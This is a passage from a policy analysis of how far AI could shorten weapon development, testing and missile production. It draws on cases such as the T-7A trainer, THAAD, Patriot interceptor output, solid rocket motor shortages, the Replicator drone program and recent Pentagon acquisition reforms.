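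These figures concern operations, which use missiles and aircraft that units already have. Staff could process targets 50 times faster without bringing the next missile into service any sooner. Faster targeting might even lengthen the wait for resupply, because a force that finds more targets can use up its munitions faster.

Maven's own development relates more directly to fielding. Work on it began in 2017, but the later addition of Claude needed no new production line and improved a system that staff already used. That addition supports the reply that a military can get around slow stages by updating software. The strength of this support depends on how long the update took to approve, test and install, and Steckler gives no dates for those steps.

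### Short measurements and ten-year programs

METR timed tasks that took hours and tracked Anthropic's progress over about a year. A weapon program lasts long enough for an early mistake to add far more time than it saved. Engineers might finish a design three months sooner with AI but overlook a flaw that testers discover five years later. A trial that ended when the engineers submitted their drawings would count that design as a success. It would also leave out the benefit if AI improved a design and prevented later repairs.

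No one has yet had time to take a major weapon from formal start to initial operational capability with AI as good as today's. A program that starts now and takes the typical eight years will reach that point around 2034. Its engineers will have changed tools many times by then, so a speed-up that researchers measure in the first year may be a poor guide to the speed-up in the final year.

The organizations in these studies also had unusual control over their own work. Anthropic can change a research plan in an afternoon and run the experiment on computers it already has. A missile contractor may need a contract change, a slot at a test range and funding that Congress has not yet approved. Anthropic's ratio of 12 to 2 therefore can't be applied directly to defense. A contractor with equally fast engineers might gain less than Anthropic because it waits on more outsiders, or it might gain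 more if bad designs cause most of its delays.

Some long projects contain very little engineering for AI to speed up. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013, tried one out in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems persisted, Congress got involved, and the Army adopted another version in June 2025, 12 years after it started, as Steckler recounts. AI might have analyzed the injury data overnight, but the Army would still have had to try the test on soldiers and settle the argument about what it should measure.

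Researchers could learn more from weapons with short development cycles. A drone maker that revises its product every few weeks could use AI on some revisions, chosen at random, and record when each revision reached military units and how often it failed there. Within a year, such a trial would cover the whole path from a need to a working weapon. Its results would apply best to other cheap drones, whose makers can afford to lose a few in testing.

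## Programs that were designed quickly and tested slowly

Some older programs reached first flight quickly without modern AI. The designers of the T-7A, an Air Force training jet, relied on digital models. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, used an airframe already on sale. The developers of THAAD, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them, hurried to begin test flights. All three then took much longer to get from first flight to service than they had taken to reach first flight.

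| Program | Start | First flight or firing | In service | Time before first flight | Time after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-7A | About late 2013 | Late 2016 | 2027 at the earliest | 3 years | At least 10 years |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout | April 2012 | October 2013 | June 2019 | 18 months | 68 months |
| THAAD | September 1992 | April 1995 | May 2008 | 31 months | 157 months |

If the work before first flight had taken no time, these programs would have been only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This seems to favor the bottleneck argument, although engineers spent much of the time after first flight on redesign, which AI might also speed up.

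### The T-7A trainer

Boeing and its partner Saab took the T-7A from concept to flight testing in 36 months using 3D design and model-based engineering, according to AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Flies First T-7A Red Hawk*. Suppliers delivered parts with precisely drilled holes, which Boeing says cut assembly hours by 80 percent.

In 2010 the Air Force expected its new trainer to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 2017, according to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023). Funding and priority decisions delayed the contract until September 2018, nearly two years after the first prototype flew. The IOC date then moved to March 2026 and later to January 2027. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reports that the trainer could still formally enter service in 2027, but GAO now expects most developmental testing to last until April 2028 and tests of lower-priority features until May 2029.

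The aircraft spent very little of this time flying. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing planned 794 test flights and made 42 percent of them, or about 330. Bad weather, maintenance and operational problems prevented the rest. Even if every flight lasted two hours, the total would be less than a month in the air over more than three years. Boeing had two prototypes and kept one flying by borrowing parts from the other.

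The early flights helped Boeing's engineers, but they did not reduce what the government had to verify. Kuehner writes in *Air Force accepts first T-7 Red Hawk, more testing* that Boeing's two prototypes had made over 500 flights by the time the Air Force accepted its own first aircraft. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation because they differ substantially from the later aircraft, according to its report *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

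The escape system has caused some of the longest delays. An explosive cord shatters the canopy, and small rockets push the seats out. In 2016 the Air Force tightened its safety standard to allow at most a 5 percent chance of even a moderate injury to the pilot, such as a concussion. Early tests showed that the blast could cause a concussion in more than 20 percent of escapes.

To test the system, engineers send a cockpit with instrumented dummies down a track and fire the seats. This takes seconds, but more than 15 months passed between one test and the next one in February 2023. In that time the Air Force and Boeing analyzed the results, agreed on design changes and prepared to test again. Part of the delay came from a dispute over how to apply the injury standard. The engineers GAO interviewed expected fairly minor changes to solve the problem, so faster design work would not have saved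 most of those months. By late 2025, the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 planned dynamic tests, according to DOT&E.

Software development has also been slow. When the jet flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, unexpected airflow moved its wings in ways the engineers did not want. They believed they could fix this in the flight control software without redesigning the aircraft. In 2023, Air Force experts predicted that the software would need five or six more versions, each taking about six months. Three years later, Boeing still expected the aircraft to need five more releases before it was usable.

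GAO's 2026 assessment attributes the latest delays mainly to additional engineering analysis, software that took longer than planned, and a shortage of available aircraft caused by missing spare parts and problems with maintenance staff. AI could plausibly help a lot with the analysis and software, but it would do less for aircraft that lack spare parts.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was more pessimistic. He called the promise of digital design "over-hyped" and said that engineers cannot learn from it how an unfamiliar design will behave, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023). That is a fair criticism of digital design as Boeing practiced it. But the T-7A program never planned a digital twin, a model that engineers keep up to date with data from the real aircraft, so the case provides little evidence about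 what a twin could do.

The Air Force is also trying to save time by combining tests. On June 25, 2026, developmental and operational testers shared a T-7A flight for the first time (Ryan, 2026, *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*). Both groups can then answer questions with one flight instead of having to schedule two.

### Fire Scout and THAAD

Northrop Grumman built the MQ-8C by combining a commercial Bell 407 helicopter with control systems from an earlier, smaller Fire Scout, which is why it could fly 18 months after the contract. The Navy held a three-week operational assessment in November 2015 and finished its main operational trials aboard a ship in June 2018. The MQ-8C reached initial operational capability a year later but did not deploy until December 2021.

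Formal operational trials filled a small part of the 68 months between first flight and IOC. Public milestones do not show how the remaining months were split between developmental flights, repairs and waits for a ship. But AI clearly could have saved little time on the airframe, because Bell had designed it long before.

Lockheed fired the THAAD missile 11 times between April 1995 and August 1999, and each flight lasted minutes. The first six attempts to hit a target failed, for reasons that included a software error, a faulty seeker and a short circuit. The next attempt after the March 1997 failure came 14 months later and also failed. The last two attempts of the series succeeded.

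In 1998 a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, described the program as a "rush to failure". Better checks on the ground could have caught many of the faults before launch, so rushing into flight tests probably delayed the program. AI that found such faults in drawings and test data would have helped more than AI that produced the first design sooner.

No THAAD missile flew between August 1999 and November 2005. Engineers were redesigning the missile to make it more reliable and easier to manufacture, and explosions at a propellant plant in 2003 delayed the new boosters. This gap accounts for about 75 of the 157 months between the first firing and the activation of the first battery in May 2008. Counting only to activation understates the time to fielding, because the Army did not give the system a conditional release for use until 2012.

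A faster redesign might have saved years if the factories could have supplied the new parts in time. Although THAAD's testing period was long, design work accounted for a large part of the delay.

These three cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because anyone who looks for programs with quick designs and slow tests will find some. The ATACMS missile does not fit the pattern, since it spent only 12 of 94 months in formal testing. Each of the three also had an unusual difficulty. The T-7A has to protect pilots of very different sizes, the Fire Scout lands on moving ships, and THAAD has to hit a missile in flight. The years after a first flight also include production, training and budget decisions as well as tests.

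### Flying, waiting and fixing

An invented example shows why it matters how testers spend their time. Suppose a 60-month test stage has six rounds. In each round, the team flies for two months, waits three months for a range or a test aircraft, and spends five months analyzing and fixing faults.

| Case | Flying | Waiting | Fixing | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six rounds | 12 | 18 | 30 | 60 |
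| Fixing ten times faster | 12 | 18 | 3 | 33 |
| The same, with waits cut in half | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 |
| The same, with four rounds instead of six | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

AI that only fixes faults faster shortens the testing stage to 33 months, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A forecaster who treated testing as purely physical would miss the 27 months saved. Once fixing is fast, waiting becomes the largest part of the stage, and managers can save another nine months by halving the wait.

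In the last row, better designs leave fewer faults to find, so the program needs only four rounds. Each round it skips also saves a wait and a series of flights.

The second row is probably optimistic, because a repair often includes new parts. If a third of the fixing time is spent making and installing hardware, and AI speeds up only the rest, fixing takes 12 months and the whole stage takes 42.

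In July 2025 the Army used its new Mid-Range Capability launcher to sink a cargo vessel during an exercise with Australia. Nine months later, according to GAO, the program office was still collecting and analyzing the data. AI might do such analysis in days once the data are in one place. But the office said the system had performed as expected, so it may have had no reason to hurry.

One program can also delay another. The Small Diameter Bomb II reached initial capability on the Navy's F/A-18E/F in January 2026, after more than five years of delays caused partly by problems in operational testing. Its debut on the F-35 is two years late and could slip two more, because the aircraft's software is not ready, a problem that better engineers on the bomb program could not fix.

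Fast programmers may also have to wait for tests. The Army's hypersonic missile program delivered less software than planned, partly because it completed fewer tests than expected. In the Modern War Institute essay, Lavelle advises building more test beds before AI arrives. That would help with this kind of delay, but it would not have settled the T-7A dispute over injury standards.

Testing's share of the budget is a poor substitute for these missing months. In a 2004 study of test costs, RAND estimated that testing takes 21 percent of development cost for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. These figures are more than twenty years old, and they measure cost rather than time. A month of waiting for a sled track costs much less than a month of flying, and a redesign between two tests may not count as testing.

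Underestimating the share of a schedule that AI can't shorten can greatly overstate the possible speedup. If testing took 21 percent of the time and AI made everything else instant, development could be almost five times as fast. In the Fire Scout program, 79 percent of the time between contract and initial operational capability came after the first flight. If AI could not have shortened any of that time, the program could have gone at most 1.26 times as fast.

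### What simulation can replace

Engineers validate a model by using it to predict the result of a trial, running the trial, and correcting the model where it was wrong. If the predictions hold at several speeds and altitudes, engineers can reasonably trust the model at the points in between and skip some flights there. They can also run thousands of simulated missions to find the few that most need a real trial.

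The Army already uses simulation in some of its testing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), it has built digital versions of its vehicle test ranges, where testers can run far more trials than on the ground and simulate weather that did not occur during the physical test. For a new air defense radar, the Army collects data from two units in Guam and uses the data in simulations before range tests. In cases like these, simulation saves time without eliminating the final trial.

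Models are least reliable for designs that behave in unfamiliar ways. An engineer on the T-7A told GAO that it is hard to predict how an aircraft will fly at steep angles to the air, either in a wind tunnel or on a computer. This is a problem for people who expect AI to invent radically new weapons, because the more a design differs from its predecessors, the less earlier data can validate a model of it. AI may reduce the number of trials needed to make the model reliable by extracting more information from each one, but the initial trials would still have to be run.

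Enemies create a different difficulty by looking for situations the designers did not think of. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance system, in one case by approaching it under a cardboard box. A simulation would have caught the weakness only if a programmer had thought to include the box. In Ukraine, jamming led drone units to control their aircraft through fiber-optic cables, so a battlefield model from before that change would test a drone against the wrong defenses.

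Live trials have the same weakness if testers follow a script. They work better when an opposing team can improvise, and Steckler recommends that the Pentagon invest in such teams and in better test environments. AI could play the opponent in simulation and cheaply find some of these tricks, but only those the simulated physics allows.

Testers need many trials to show that failures are rare. If 59 independent trials produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent, they need 299 trials without a failure. Few programs can afford to fire 299 expensive missiles in tests.

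The Air Force has to infer the injury risk of the T-7A's escape system from the pressures and accelerations that test dummies record, because it won't have enough ejections to prove the 5 percent limit by counting injuries. Even if all 22 planned dynamic tests ejected both occupants, there would be only 44 ejections, and the engineers changed the design along the way. Officials told GAO that little test data exist on how a blast in a closed cockpit injures the brain. A better computer would not remove that uncertainty, but better injury data might, and they could also shorten arguments about what a test result means.

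Some real trials are too dangerous to run with people on board, so the Navy uses a remotely controlled ship to test whether a vessel's defenses can stop weapons aimed at it. GAO has urged the Navy to decide whether to keep this capability and to make a coherent plan for digital test infrastructure. The two are linked because without the ship, the Navy would have less evidence for validating its simulations.

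### Few programs have a full digital twin

Only four of 48 programs in GAO's 2026 assessment have developed or plan to develop a full digital twin of the whole system: an Army assault aircraft, a set of missile-warning satellites, the Navy's MQ-25 drone and a future attack submarine. All four are still working out how to implement their plans. The MQ-25's twin receives data from manufacturers once a quarter, though the Navy wants to make the updates automatic.

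Another four programs are working on digital twins that will not receive data in real time. Four of the 48 programs are testing or plan to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. Physical trials remain much more common. GAO considered them applicable to 41 programs, and at least 30 of those have tested or plan to test a complete physical prototype under operational conditions. Only five of the 41 plan to connect the prototype to a digital twin or a similar data system.

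Program offices mostly cite cost and access to data as obstacles to digital twins. A twin requires money, software and specialists before it saves anything. Contractors may own the data, older systems may be hard to connect, and classified networks make sharing harder. Some offices also think the effort would not be worthwhile. The Army decided against a twin for its hypersonic weapon because it plans only three batteries, and the Mid-Range Capability office judged that a twin would cost more than it was worth so late in the program.

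Hardly anyone has tried digital twins on a complete weapon, so neither side has a measured effect on fielding time, and the low adoption rate is not evidence that twins fail. GAO's confidence in twins comes largely from commercial companies, and a company that updates a product every year gets more chances to correct its model than a program that flies a few missiles.

Use of digital engineering should rise, because Pentagon policy requires it for programs that began after December 21, 2023, unless an official grants an exception. In December 2025 Congress told the military departments to develop a standard framework for it. AI could also make digital twins cheaper by writing the code that connects old databases, but it can't give the government rights to data that a contractor owns.

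### How testers lose time before testing starts

GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy in December 2025. Most repeat the same three requests to different parts of the Pentagon: involve testers when a program writes its acquisition strategy, test in repeated cycles with digital twins, and make formal agreements with users to get their feedback throughout.

The first request addresses a delay caused by contracting rather than physics. Air Force testers depend on program officials to obtain a contractor's data and models through the contract, and in some cases the negotiations took an extra year. AI that analyzed the contractor's models faster would not have shortened that wait. Officials in nearly half of the programs GAO examined had not asked testers for advice when writing their strategies.

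Repeated testing could help engineers fix faults. Staff at the Air Force Test Center said that, in the past, they usually shared findings only after someone had signed the test report, so engineers might learn about a fault well after the testers had found it. If engineers got the data the same day, they could start on a repair while the aircraft was still at the range. With AI, the repair might be ready for the next flight.

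The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the one on user agreements because it considers its existing consultation with the fleet sufficient. The Navy and other officials objected that GAO was unfairly blaming testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to blame testing, which it compared to a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals problems from earlier stages. THAAD supports that view, since skipping the tests would have left the faults in the missile.

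Nobody has estimated how many months these changes would save. The Pentagon asked GAO for the likely costs and savings, but GAO offered no figures. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes staff cuts at DOT&E that may also make it harder to oversee new methods.

### Software that flies again within days

Testing can go much faster when only the software changes. The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to try out new flight software. In December 2022, engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, put AI pilots on it, and they could change the software and fly again within days. By September 2023, the AI was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

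The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. It found differences between the simulations and the real flights, but could correct them quickly because the aircraft was already built and available. In terms of the invented example, the team had cut fixing time from months to days and waited little between flights.

Engineers can fly a new AI pilot on the X-62A without first proving that it is safe in every situation. The aircraft's safety system monitors for dangerous maneuvers and can hand control back to proven software, and two pilots in the cockpit can also take over. Saab's Gripen E fighter uses a related approach, keeping its flight-critical software separate from its mission software. Helsing's AI pilot flew on a Gripen E three times between May 28 and June 3, 2025.

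Both aircraft are evidence that a military can shorten its own testing, particularly for upgrades to equipment it already has. Neither effort required qualifying a new airframe, engine or ejection seat, and neither put its AI pilot into service. Fielding the software requires more evidence than an experiment does, because units will use it without a test team standing by. A missile also has no pilot to take over, and each flight destroys the missile, so engineers who can rewrite its guidance software overnight still need another missile to test the new version in flight.

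## Production figures and the time needed to build in quantity

A serious war can quickly use up the first unit's new missiles, after which the force depends on how fast factories can supply more. According to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), the United States fired over 1,000 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, in the 2026 war with Iran, but received only 172 in fiscal 2026. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years.

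### An invented order for 2,000 missiles

Suppose a military orders 2,000 missiles of a type that a factory already makes. The first one arrives after 24 months, and the factory then delivers 500 a year. The order takes six years, two of waiting and four of deliveries.

| Case | Years to first delivery | Missiles per year | Years until all 2,000 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 2 | 500 | 6 |
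| Output doubled | 2 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Lead time halved | 1 | 500 | 5 |
| Both changes | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Output raised in yearly steps | 2 | 500, then 750, then 1,000 | 4.75 |

Designing weapons faster changes none of these totals. It might let the military order a new missile sooner, but the wait after the order would be just as long.

Extra output is worth more to a force that is fighting. If troops fire 250 missiles a year, the original factory, which makes 500 a year, adds only 250 a year to the stock. Doubling its output to 1,000 raises that to 750, so the stock grows three times as fast.

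### Patriot interceptors and other missiles

Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that it delivered 620 of the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, in 2025, after raising production by more than 60 percent in two years. In January 2026 it announced a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to increase capacity to about 2,000 a year. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company should triple its capacity by 2030. At both the recent and the planned rates of growth, output doubles about every three years.

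The other figures come from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Park at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization. Park estimates how long the military will need to replace what it fired at Iran.

| Missile | Recent yearly output | Capacity goal | Requested for fiscal 2027 | First deliveries from that request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | About 650 | 2,000 | 3,203 | May 2029 |
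| THAAD | 96 | 400 | 857 | Mid-2029 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | 785 | March 2030 |

About half of new Patriot interceptors go to allies. If that continued, the Pentagon's 3,203 interceptors would take almost ten years to deliver at the current production rate and a little over three years at 2,000 a year. The Pentagon could get them sooner by making allies wait, and it may already be making Japan wait for the 400 Tomahawks it ordered.

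Park divides the wait for a missile into three periods. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, officials expect to sign a contract 6 months after Congress provides the money. The first missile should arrive 36 months later, and the rest of the year's order over the following 11 months, 53 months in total. If AI made contracting instant, the total would fall to 47 months, a speed-up of only 1.13 times.

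Much of the 36 months may be time spent waiting in a queue. According to Park, this period gets longer when orders exceed a company's capacity, or when the company delivers allies' missiles in between. Extra capacity could therefore bring forward the first delivery as well as the last.

Old budget decisions also partly explain today's low output. The Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so the stock should recover within about a year, even though US forces fired more than 1,100 at Iran. The Pentagon bought an average of only 225 Patriots and 86 Tomahawks a year, and those stocks will take three years or more to recover. Park concludes that money is no longer the problem and that the military now lacks time.

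### What limits the output of rocket motors

According to the Pentagon's budget documents, existing tooling could produce at most 2,000 Patriot missiles a year, about three times what Lockheed makes. Reaching that rate would require more workers and parts. One of the scarcest parts is the solid rocket motor, a propellant-filled case that powers nearly every major American missile.

The number of American companies making solid rocket motors fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Several others are entering the business, but they need the same nozzles, igniters and chemicals. The chief executive of L3Harris, one of the two established makers, said a newcomer would have to go to "the back of the line" at its suppliers.

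Some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive, and propellants and other energetic materials can take a year. Only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient of the propellant. Another company, Helicon, wants to become the second supplier of a binder that most motors use. After it gets funding, it will need 18 to 24 months to qualify its production and start deliveries. In January 2026 it was still waiting for a $15 million Pentagon contract delayed by budget trouble.

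Accidents can remove capacity suddenly. In October 2025 an explosion killed 16 people at a Tennessee plant that supplied energetic materials to several motor makers.

The shortage also extends to specialized workers, whom isstracker.pl's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* lists among the weak points, along with inspection capacity. The article covers a CSIS study, Rumbaugh and Karako's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*. Three companies with an interest in missile spending helped pay for the study, but the long lead times point to the same problem.

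Money can remove some of these limits quickly. Breaking Defense reports that after L3Harris paid for tooling at a company that makes motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. The extra cases are useful only if there is propellant to fill them, however, and Northrop Grumman, the other established motor maker, has invested over $1 billion in its motor plants and still expects doubling output to take four years.

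In 2026 the Pentagon began focusing more on suppliers. The Department of War (2026) listed nine investments worth $191 million since December 2024, including one in the first American source of a rayon fiber that protects nozzles from heat. According to Oliverio (2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*), agreements in August added a second source of Patriot motors and more ignition safety devices. L3Harris received a $4.7 billion deal in September (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*), and Boeing won a contract in October to make more seekers, the sensors that guide the interceptor to its target (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*).

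The Pentagon's long-term goal is to buy nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Even if Lockheed reached both capacity goals and sold nothing to allies, it would need almost six years to make that many.

Northrop argues that government purchasing practices are a bigger obstacle than factory capacity. According to isstracker.pl's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*, it wants longer purchase commitments so that companies throughout the supply chain can justify investing. Northrop would profit from such commitments, but the JASSM's quick recovery suggests that its argument has some merit.

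### Replicator promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds

Replicator tested whether the Pentagon could buy cheap weapons in quantity, mostly without designing new ones. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon chose several small aircraft, uncrewed boats and the Switchblade 600, a drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. By August 2025 it had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

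Fielding hundreds of drones in two years is fast compared with the eight years or more that major programs take to reach IOC. But hundreds of drones do little to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, which was Hicks's goal.

Two officials who worked on Replicator mostly blamed bureaucracy when Steckler interviewed them. Hicks had used the services' existing money instead of asking for a separate budget, hoping to avoid new bureaucracy. In return, the services made the team use their existing contracting arrangements. A committee from the services picked the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical expertise to choose well. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for the munition.

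The committee's choices also limited the quantity. Most of the drones delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon sought $300 million for Replicator in fiscal 2023 and got another $200 million in 2024. That $500 million would have bought at most 5,000 Switchblades, with nothing left for boats or software.

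Some evidence suggests that factory capacity also limited deliveries. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until the summer of 2025, said that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the assembly line when he left, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). Steckler also partly blames the weak industrial base. But late contracts could also explain late deliveries, because even an efficient manufacturer may miss the deadline if officials sign its contract 15 months into a 24-month program. Measuring how much delay each cause added would require the contract dates and monthly output, and the Pentagon has kept most details of the program secret.

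Some of the trouble was technical. Responsible Statecraft cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting on glitches and difficulty integrating the systems. AI might well have helped with those problems, but it would not have merged the two Switchblade offices.

On balance, Replicator is better evidence of delay from contracting and organization than from factories. In October 2023, Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's timeline only in very limited circumstances, and only outside the normal rules. Replicator's defenders reply that its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. After Replicator missed its deadline, the Pentagon restructured the effort under a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Asia Times reports.

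Drone Dominance, a later program with much larger targets, called for 12 companies to make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each between February and July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. In later phases, fewer companies are to make as many as 150,000 at $2,300 each. The plan is to buy about 340,000 drones over two years.

### Chinese components and American data centers

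Orders on that scale will run into a shortage of parts. Chinese companies make 90 percent of the commercial drones sold in the United States, and American law limits Chinese components in weapons. Steckler writes that one manufacturer told reporters this makes components for American drones "literally 100 times more expensive." Even drones on the Pentagon's approved list often contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

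American labor is expensive as well. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Robots could reduce this disadvantage, because a machine costs about the same to run in either country.

Larger uncrewed boats face a different shortage. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds them, told Steckler that some electronic components for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. The boats also need engines from manufacturers such as Caterpillar, which uses the same engines in generators it sells to AI data centers. The boats are therefore already competing with data centers for production capacity. More spending on AI could speed up the design of such a boat but make its builder wait longer for an engine.

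### How AI could shorten production itself

AI can help with production before anyone builds a robot, because much of the delay comes from problems that engineers and planners solve by thinking.

One way to speed up production is to design a weapon that is easier to make. In the summer of 2026 Lockheed announced a simpler Patriot interceptor, the ACE, at half the price of the MSE. Its motor fires once instead of twice, and it destroys its target with an exploding warhead instead of hitting it directly, according to *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* (Sprenger, 2026). The ACE is only for relatively simple threats, but each one fired at them saves an MSE for a harder target. Lockheed is discussing production in several other countries, which might have trouble making the more complex missile. If AI can find many such simplifications, faster design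 would shorten production, an effect that Amdahl's law leaves out.

AI could also search for spare capacity. Engineers at the weapons company Anduril noticed that one of their nozzle suppliers had machines that could wind motor cases, and taught the supplier to make them. Anduril has since fired motors with those cases, Breaking Defense reports. Software with data on every supplier's equipment could look for thousands of such matches. It could also schedule plants so that machines rarely sit idle for lack of one part.

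Substituting materials is harder because a propellant's 10 to 12 ingredients are balanced so that it burns at the right rate and doesn't crack. If a company changes even the brand of aluminum powder, it has to redevelop the formula and requalify the propellant, and perhaps the motor and the whole missile. AI may greatly shorten the search for a new formula, but engineers still have to make and test-fire the propellant. Ursa Major, a new motor maker, plans to use fewer ingredients across all its motors so that it depends on fewer suppliers.

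Knowing about a weak point in a supply chain also doesn't fix it. The software company Govini had flagged the Tennessee explosives plant as a supply risk before it blew up, but someone still had to pay for a second plant and build it.

### Robots that build robots

*The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes the most ambitious case for faster production. They expect physical output to accelerate in three stages.

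1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to do and how to do it better. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
3. Microscopic machines build almost anything that physics allows, and copy themselves in days or weeks.

If production doubled every year, the invented order for 2,000 missiles would take 4.25 years instead of 6. The factory would deliver 500 missiles in the first year of deliveries and 1,000 in the second, then produce at a rate of 2,000 a year. An immediate one-time doubling would fill the order slightly sooner. But by the fifth year of deliveries, a factory that kept doubling would make 8,000 missiles a year. The industrial explosion therefore matters most in a long rivalry and much less in a war that starts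 soon after the first robots arrive.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the estimate for the second stage with government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each used. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore run robots, and calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

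Today's economy can't grow like this because it would run out of workers for new factories. Robots remove that limit, and Binder thinks they will be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works 24 hours a day and replaces labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The early years would be slower. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double, because there would be few robots and few machine tools to make them with. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Investors competing for machinery would push up the prices of physical goods, so a missile maker might find it harder to get parts, as Blue Water already does with engines.

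Binder also answers several objections:

- Some tasks may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder replies, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to that one.
- Minerals may become scarce. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years.
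- Governments may restrict the robots. Binder expects this to slow growth but not to stop it, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer and better armed. He holds to roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

These answers are stronger for the whole economy than for a particular missile. Workers freed from an assembly line can't immediately inspect rocket propellant. Even a table of 402 industries groups many products together, so a model can show chemical production doubling while one plant remains the only source of ammonium perchlorate. Rules about explosives could also stay in force in a country that welcomes robots. Tom Karako of CSIS points out that some motor ingredients are regulated by both the Pentagon and a second federal agency, which he considers unproductive (Breaking Defense, 2026). Automation would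 not remove this overlap, although Congress could.

Still, yearly doubling is closer to current practice than it sounds. Patriot output is already on course to double about every three years with human workers and ordinary contracts, and Helicon expects to have a qualified chemical supply within two years of funding. The less familiar part of the claim is that output would keep doubling every year without running out of workers.

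The evidence on robots so far consists mainly of prices and demonstrations. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder puts production of the robots his scenario needs at "near zero today" and expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI. A better test of the argument would be to measure how long a group of robots takes to build an equal number of new ones, including their motors, chips and batteries. Nobody can do this until the necessary factories exist.

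## What happened when approval steps were cut in 2025 and 2026

Unlike building a propellant plant, abolishing a review takes only a signed memo. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Pentagon leaders ended the joint requirements process, reorganized acquisition, set a 30-day deadline for adopting new AI models, and cut most of the staff who oversee operational testing. These changes provide only a rough before-and-after test of how much approvals slow fielding, because the reforms are about a year old and a major program takes over 12 years on average to reach initial operational capability (IOC).

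| Change | Earlier duration | Target | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of JCIDS | More than 103 days of joint review for the documents GAO sampled | 15 days for the joint reviews that remain | JCIDS is gone; the 15 days is a target, not a measurement |
| Acquisition Transformation Strategy | Over 12 years to IOC | New portfolio executives in charge of all major acquisition within two years | First executives in place; reforms still under way in July |
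| Rule on new AI models | Three to six months or longer to authorize software for a network | 30 days after a model's public release | The 30 days is a target, not a measurement |
| Barrier Removal Board | Depends on the rule | Monthly meetings to waive rules that no law requires | Some overdue barriers removed |

### The end of the joint requirements process

Under JCIDS, a service that wanted a new weapon usually wrote two documents. The first described a gap in what the joint force could do, and the second proposed a particular weapon and set standards for judging it. Offices across the Pentagon commented on each document, the service replied, and boards of senior officers approved it. One purpose was to make sure the services' equipment worked together. In the second battle of Fallujah, in 2004, the Army used radios while the Marines mostly used internet chat, and the two forces struggled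 to communicate.

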